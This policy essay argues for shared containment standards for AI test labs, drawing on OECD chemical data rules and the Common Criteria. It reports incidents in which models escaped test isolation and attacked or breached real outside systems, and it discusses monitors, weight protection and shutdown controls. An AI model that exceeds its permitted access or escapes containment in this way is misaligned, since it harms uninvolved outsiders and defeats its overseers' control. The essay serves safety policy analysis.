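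OpenAI had a similar failure in a test with Irregular. OpenAI had told its model that it had no internet access, and the model attacked a real website that happened to have the target's invented name. Irregular traced its customers' cases to a single fault in one test scenario, according to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. It fixed the fault, notified those affected, and has since worked on documenting and rechecking its environments.

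Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to future risk because the failures weren't independent. One wrong setting exposed every run that used it, and one contractor's mistake affected two competing developers.

Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half affected outsiders. The writer co-founded a security company and so has an interest in the subject, but he gives specific examples of delay. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach involving the government's Medicare portal.

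A simulated target reduces the danger. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, ran its 32-step attack test on a simulated company network. But the target in OpenAI's test with Irregular was also invented, so a simulation protects outsiders only if the lab isolates it from outside systems.

### What a common standard would cover

The closest thing to a draft standard is a list of ten voluntary practices that the US Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, published on 16 October with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. By then CAISI had become CAISSI, because an executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The table combines the practices, as described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, with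 other rules that a common standard could adopt.

| Subject | What the standard could require | Existing model for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Single-use systems, with network access only to listed addresses through a monitored gateway | US practices |
| Model weights | Limits on every channel through which a person or a model could copy them | US practices |
| Monitoring | Live monitors and logs that the model can't reach, and automatic shutdown | US practices |
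| Staff vetting | Background checks and employer-controlled devices | Anthropic's rules for its higher customer tiers |
| Incident reporting | Notice to victims and the government, including near misses, by a fixed deadline | US practices, which set no common deadline |
| Independence | Outside auditors with no stake in the result | US practices recommend outside auditors |

Under the practices, labs should expect that models "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Before a lab restarts testing after an incident, it should confirm that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the model did. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a test begins or resumes.

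A common standard also needs a common definition of an incident. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic told Congress its cases were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back. Misconfiguration would not excuse a lab under the US practices, whose examples include a model exploiting a weakness caused by human error. But the practices exclude actions that an outside attacker tricks a model into taking. The victim suffers the same harm either way, so a reporting rule should probably cover both.

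The SC Media commentary suggests another requirement, a lasting record of how each test was set up. If a contractor discovers a wrong setting three months later, its customers need to know which of their runs used it. After July, Anthropic could search its old runs, but a smaller developer might not have kept enough data to do so.

### Equal within a state and equal between states

"The same standards" can mean that developers, government institutes and contractors in one country follow the same rules, or that different countries adopt the same rules. The Irregular cases mainly support common rules within a country. If strict rules bind only developers, a developer can give its riskiest tests to a contractor that the rules don't cover.

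Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes strong security duties, but only for developers that train very large models and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Governments and industry would set separate standards for outside evaluators. Those standards would need to be just as strict about containment, because a small contractor can hold a model as dangerous as the developer's. Government labs would need the same strictness, since a lab that tests models from five competing companies may be a better target for a spy than any of those companies.

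Equal standards across countries matter because a developer usually sells the same model in several of them. Suppose, as an illustration, that four governments each insist on a 30-day test in their own lab. Done one after another, the tests take 120 days, or more than two release cycles at the 2026 pace. Done at the same time, they take 30 days, but four labs hold a version without safeguards. If each lab has a 2 per cent chance of a containment failure, the chance of at least one failure rises from 2 per cent with one lab to about 8 per cent with four. Accepting another country's test can therefore reduce risk as well as save time, although a second lab might notice a danger that the first missed.

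If only one country's labs have strict rules, a developer can have the test done where the rules are looser, often without sending the weights abroad, since foreign testers can use a hosted model. If no other government trusts the result, the strict country has to repeat the work or accept the model untested. Where testing is voluntary, the developer can instead leave out the most realistic tests, which are also the most dangerous to run.

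A containment standard doesn't require a developer to stop training, so it reduces a state's lead much less than a 60-day waiting period does. Fist and colleagues want any new policy to avoid disadvantaging more cautious labs and countries, and a rule that binds every lab equally does that better than a voluntary one.

### The OECD system for chemical safety data

Chemical regulators had a similar problem in the 1970s. Each country wanted proof that a new pesticide or industrial chemical was safe, so a company might have to repeat the same animal tests for every market. Regulators also had reason to distrust the results after American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest contract labs, had falsified studies. A court convicted three of its former executives in 1983.

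In 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. Members must accept safety data from one another's labs if those labs followed two sets of rules. The OECD's test guidelines set out how to do each test, so that a study of skin irritation, for example, uses the same method everywhere. Its principles of good laboratory practice require the lab to make one named director responsible for each study, have staff who take no part in the study check it, and keep the raw data so that inspectors can reconstruct what happened.

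Each government inspects its own labs, and inspectors from other member countries check how well it does so. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997. A new participant first accepts data from the others, and they have to accept its data only after its inspection system passes a review. India, Brazil and South Africa have all completed this process, but China had not by 2025. In *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), the OECD estimated that the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

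Members have to accept the data but can draw their own conclusions, so France and Japan can read the same study and reach different decisions about banning a chemical. This arrangement would suit AI, since a European regulator could accept an American lab's measurement of a model's hacking ability and still demand stronger safeguards before allowing the model to be sold.

AI testing isn't ready for the whole system because the tests are immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to generalize results much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluating several AI agents working together was "a mess". Governments could agree now on lab rules for isolation and record-keeping, which are much better understood, and add common test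 methods as the science improves.

### The Common Criteria arrangement for IT security

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smartcards. The maker pays a licensed lab, usually a private company, to test a product against a written specification. A national certification body checks the lab's work and issues a certificate, which the other members recognise. The United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany signed the first recognition arrangement in 1998, and more than 30 countries now take part. Some accept certificates but don't issue them. That role would suit countries that buy AI models but have no test lab.

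Until 2014, members accepted one another's certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of scrutiny. They then lowered the general limit to the second level, partly because labs in different countries had not applied the higher levels consistently. Products tested against a jointly written specification can still get wider recognition, and a smaller group of European countries continued to accept higher levels from one another. The deepest AI tests would probably also begin within a small group of allies.

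The system has been slow. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that an evaluation at the fourth level could take up to two years. A leading AI developer now releases about 15 models in that time. A certificate also covers only one version of a product in a particular configuration. Windows 2000 received a fourth-level certificate in 2002, and Microsoft had to keep fixing security flaws in it for years afterwards. AI regulators would therefore do better to certify the test lab than each model. A lab's isolation and staff change more slowly than the models it tests, although the lab would need a new inspection after any major change.

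### What governments and companies have agreed so far

The United States has testing agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements are with CAISI and allow tests in classified settings, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Meta, which later disclosed its own incident, was not one of the five.

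CAISI's position weakened soon afterwards. The White House told it to take down the announcement of the May agreements and stop publishing assessments while officials carried out the June executive order on model reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally, but foreign regulators can't rely on results they haven't seen.

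Under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this means nobody outside the NSA can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models while the agencies keep the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on money from AI developers.

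Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. The evaluators would check whether each company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product, according to The Indian Express. The companies have given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets, thezvi writes. Embedded evaluators might have noticed the early signs of trouble at OpenAI. They would have been less likely to spot the fault at Irregular unless their access extended to contractors.

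Some American states are also creating rules for auditors. California has a registry that makes them easier to find and supervise, and Illinois has an audit law that creates demand for their work. But many auditors only read documents and interview staff, so being qualified to audit a company shouldn't also permit them to run a model without safeguards. Federal legislation could still override these state laws, as the White House has proposed.

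The EU has gone furthest in setting common expectations. Its voluntary code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators in most cases, protect model weights, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. US federal law sets no equivalent general deadline for reporting AI incidents. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, and 80,000 Hours sees signs that a requirement to report incidents to Congress could win a veto-proof majority. However, the EU's AI Act and code apply to developers and don't license test labs.

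National institutes have cooperated since 2024, when the American and British ones published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In February 2025 the American institute, as CAISI was then called, chose the company Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. Developers would be able to test a model once and share the results with institutes abroad, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* described a network of ten members that could use such results. The members were not obliged to accept them. Scale also sold training data to AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of the company, which shows how quickly an evaluator can lose its independence.

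The unpublished American framework could make this cooperation harder if it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which Conner lists as an open question. Allies could then test American models only after launch, so they would have to trust the American test results or delay the models in their own markets.

### Small evaluators, secret tests and foreign labs

Strict rules could drive small evaluators out of the market. METR spends about $5 million a year. If secure facilities, monitoring and vetting cost $1 million, they would take a fifth of its budget but hardly matter to a large developer. That might leave only a few big contractors that also sell other services to AI companies. NPR already describes the relationship between outside evaluators and the companies they assess as lopsided, with possible conflicts of interest for the evaluators.

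Governments could reduce the cost by letting small evaluators use shared secure facilities and by matching the rules to the danger. A team that asks a public chatbot questions needs little more than ordinary office security. The full standard should apply when testers have a model with reduced safeguards that can run programs or reach a network. Exempting small evaluators would be a mistake, because a small lab's model can do as much damage as a large one's.

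Secrecy is harder to deal with, because publishing a test of how well a model can help make a weapon could teach people to make one, and the NSA won't show foreign officials all its methods. But a government can keep the test questions secret and still let inspectors check the isolation and monitoring around the tests. The Common Criteria arrangement lets members refuse certificates for systems that protect classified information. An AI arrangement could make a similar exception for test results but still require classified labs to meet the same containment rules, checked by inspectors with security clearance. Allies would get less from these labs than from open ones, but they would know it was safe to supply the labs with models.

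Rival states may refuse inspection. The American framework relies on cooperation from developers and was "never going to be the right tool" for China's leading open models, according to an adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Other governments can test a Chinese open-weight model in their own labs instead of trusting Chinese results, but they can't see whether Chinese labs keep their own tests contained. All four companies in TechRadar's count are American, which could mean that Chinese labs have had fewer accidents or that they disclose less.

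Individual Chinese labs might be included before Beijing joins, as some have been in the chemical system. Those labs invited European inspectors so that foreign regulators would accept their data. An AI lab that wanted to sell abroad might do the same for a separate test facility, without opening the rest of its research. A military lab almost certainly would not, so the standard would have no effect there. The complying states would still prevent accidents in their own labs, though they would work slightly more slowly.

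A standard that many states can accept might also be too weak. If developers only had to write a containment plan, a careless lab could get the same certificate as a careful one, and governments that had tested models themselves might stop. The standard therefore needs measurable requirements, such as confirmation by outsiders that a test environment is sealed. It also needs to let each state set stricter rules for labs on its territory. After a serious incident, members should be able to suspend recognition of a lab until inspectors have confirmed that the problem is fixed. A small group of states that enforces such rules would probably do more for safety than a large one that can't expel a bad lab.
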